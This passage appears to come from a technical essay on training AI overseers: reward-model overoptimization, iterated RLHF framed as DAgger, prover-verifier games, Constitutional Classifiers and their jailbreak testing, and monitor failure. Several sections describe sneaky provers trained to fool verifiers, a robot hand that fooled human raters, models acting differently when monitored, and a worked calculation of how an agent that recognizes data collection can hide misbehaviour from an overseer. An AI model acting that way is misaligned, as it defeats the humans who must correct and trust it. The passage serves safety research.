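where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log M, since optimizing any further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In their experiments every comparison came from answers by the same initial model, so the law describes the value of more recordings of the same kind.

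### Fresh comparisons as a form of DAgger

Developers can instead collect comparisons on the answers that the current model gives. This procedure, iterated RLHF, follows DAgger closely:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current language model.
2. Ask people which answer in each pair is better.
3. Add these comparisons to all the earlier ones and retrain the reward model.
4. Train the language model against the new reward model and return to step 1.

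The reward model is the learner, the people are the expert who can be queried, and the language model's answers are the states that the learner's own behaviour led to.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds split a total distance d equally, the final gold score rises by βd log k, which would make the highest achievable gain k times as large. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and they warn that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

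In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Keeping every comparison worked better than keeping only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, which supports DAgger's practice of aggregating data. But most variants improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

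The most reliable choice was to restart each round from the original language model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest optimized model, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This does not refute the prediction, which assumes many short steps, because these rounds were long enough to overshoot. Developers who continue from the latest model therefore have to stop each round early.

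DAgger's no-regret argument offers a partial explanation for the improvement. In each round, a language model is trained against the current reward model, and its answers become the next round's data. No-regret methods work even if an adversary chooses the data in every round. With enough rounds, at least one reward model must therefore be about as accurate on the answers of the language model trained against it as the best single reward model would be on all the answers collected. Four rounds are too few for this guarantee to mean much, and neural networks do not meet its mathematical conditions. The guarantee also does not apply if developers use the same reward model to train another language model.

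### Provers that practise deceiving a verifier

Iterated RLHF reveals only the mistakes that the current language model happens to exploit. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to look for such mistakes. Their task was school mathematics with known answers. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged them. Each round had two stages:

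1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. In its helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

Both models restart from their initial weights in the next round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

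The aim is a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game has both properties if the verifier commits to its policy first and the prover can be any function. Training real networks is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

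Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more training to make its errors convincing. The researchers then attacked the verifier from each round with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. The attacks succeeded against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size only in round 0, before the verifier had seen any sneaky solutions. Two of the three kinds kept succeeding against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. These results are better than those in Go, where repeated retraining failed the same kind of test, but each attack stopped after 8,000 training steps and the mathematics was easy. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

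Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds and the sneaky prover's work less accurately, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Practice against the verifier therefore seems to produce errors that people also miss.

The method also made the helpful prover less accurate: it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by training a solver only for correctness and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier can check them. The translator kept the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), while an ordinary prover in the same set-up reached 22.3%. That prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which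 may account for some of the difference. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

### A safety classifier trained on attacks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons:

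1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Programs translate, reword and disguise these examples, and a language model invents further attacks based on known ones.
4. The developers train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

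About 180 people competing for cash prizes spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that guarded a language model with classifiers. No reported attack got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of attacks in a test set built partly from techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the same language model without classifiers. The test used automated attacks rather than people working against that version, so a determined attacker might do better.

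*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later testing, some harmful answers looked harmless without the requests that had produced them. More examples would not have taught the answer classifier to recognize these, because it judged answers without the requests. Anthropic's new classifiers therefore judge each answer together with its request. To save computing, the latest system first applies a simple formula to the guarded model's internal activations, then passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This resembles a learner's request for help and has the same weakness, because the larger classifier never checks what the first stage lets through.

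In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
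| Two stages, using activations | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that flaws became rarer. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover between three and four flaws on average, but would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Prize rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the prize programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the third system that worked on all the questions, which suggests that the counts understate what a skilled attacker can do.

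Retraining can also correct a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests. Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the biology part of the constitution for Claude Fable 5, and retrained the classifier to block fewer of these requests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful ones.

### Whether the labeller is right

DAgger assumes the expert's answer is correct in every state the learner reaches. Kirchner and colleagues met this condition with an answer key. Sharma and colleagues came close by choosing each example's category before generating the example, so they knew most labels in advance.

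In RLHF the labels depend on what people notice. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People approved, so more labels from them would have confirmed the mistake. An overseer's error on an agent's outputs is at most its disagreement with the labeller plus the labeller's own error. Fresh labels reduce only the disagreement. The labeller's error can grow, because an agent rewarded for approval also moves towards whatever fools the labeller. A person who misjudges one ordinary answer in a hundred may misjudge nearly all the answers such an agent eventually gives.

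Labels from models have similar problems. Developers already use trained verifiers as reward models for mathematical proofs, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). But Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) that models often reward a proof's style or procedure instead of its validity. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones.

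Repeated questioning helps only if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If a verifier misses a flawed argument half the time, the argument has a probability of about 0.001 of surviving ten independent rounds. But if the verifier misses the flaw because it lacks the relevant knowledge, it may do so every time, and the probability stays at one half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that earlier guarantees for this kind of questioning assumed independent rounds.

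### Whether a mistake can be undone

Recoverability measures how much harm one mistake does if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a reward model, this depends largely on the developers. If they have kept the original language model, they can discard an overoptimized version and lose only one round of training. If they continue training the overoptimized version, the experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that a better reward model may not repair it.

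A safety classifier cannot take back an answer that a user has already read. Stopping an answer partway limits the damage, provided the rest of the system stops releasing text once the classifier flags it. In the 2025 test, a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

One leaked answer may still be of little use to someone who needs many. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process. If the process has ten independent steps, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all of them. The steps are not independent if a single technique works on every question, so the tests concentrated on such techniques.

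Monitors of agents that act on computers have less room for error. If a monitor lets through a command that deletes the only copy of a database, even a perfect overseer cannot undo the damage. The recoverability bound u is then as large as the remaining value of the task, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

### Agents that behave well while data are collected

DAgger's guarantee covers the states that come up during training. For an overseer, these are the outputs that the agent produces while developers collect labels, and the labels limit the overseer's error on those outputs. If the agent follows a different policy in deployment, the labels don't limit the error on outputs that only the new policy produces, for which the coverage coefficient is infinite.

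More rounds of collection would not help, because they would add more examples of good behaviour. The overseer would agree with the labeller on nearly everything and appear reliable. This corresponds to an opponent in the three-state game who stays out of state 3 until training is over.

The agent can keep most of its misbehaviour out of the overseer's training data even if it sometimes mistakes data collection for use. Suppose it misbehaves in one task in 100 during use, but recognizes data collection 99% of the time and then behaves well. Only one collected task in 10,000 will show misbehaviour. If the overseer needs 50 examples to learn what the misbehaviour looks like, developers must collect about 500,000 tasks instead of 5,000. Even an agent that isn't trying to hide anything may produce outputs in use that the overseer has never seen, for example if its tasks are short during collection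 and long in use.

Sneaky provers and synthetic attacks partly avoid this problem, because developers do not have to wait for the agent to misbehave. But they cover only misbehaviour that another model can produce. Kirchner and colleagues limit their practical definition of soundness to provers of the same kind as the one under test, so it offers no assurance about a more capable agent. Letting the overseer abstain on unfamiliar outputs brings back the drawbacks of abstention and does not catch harmful outputs that look familiar.

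The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, models sometimes changed how they performed depending on whether they were being monitored. Monitored sessions are a natural source of examples for training an overseer, so this change could leave gaps in the training data. The finding does not show that models do this to influence an overseer's training, or how often it would happen in ordinary use.

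Other changes are making outputs harder to judge even when developers can collect them. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and when they do write it out, they are better at omitting things if told to.

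Training an agent against an overseer can make the agent harder to oversee. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors during training, and the accidental grading of written reasoning, among the possible causes of less informative reasoning. Using DAgger to retrain a monitor of written reasoning on the agent's latest outputs improves the monitor, but using its verdicts to train the agent may remove the evidence it relies on. Kim and Lee's division of labour may reduce that pressure, because their verifier grades only the translator's version, not the solver's own reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.
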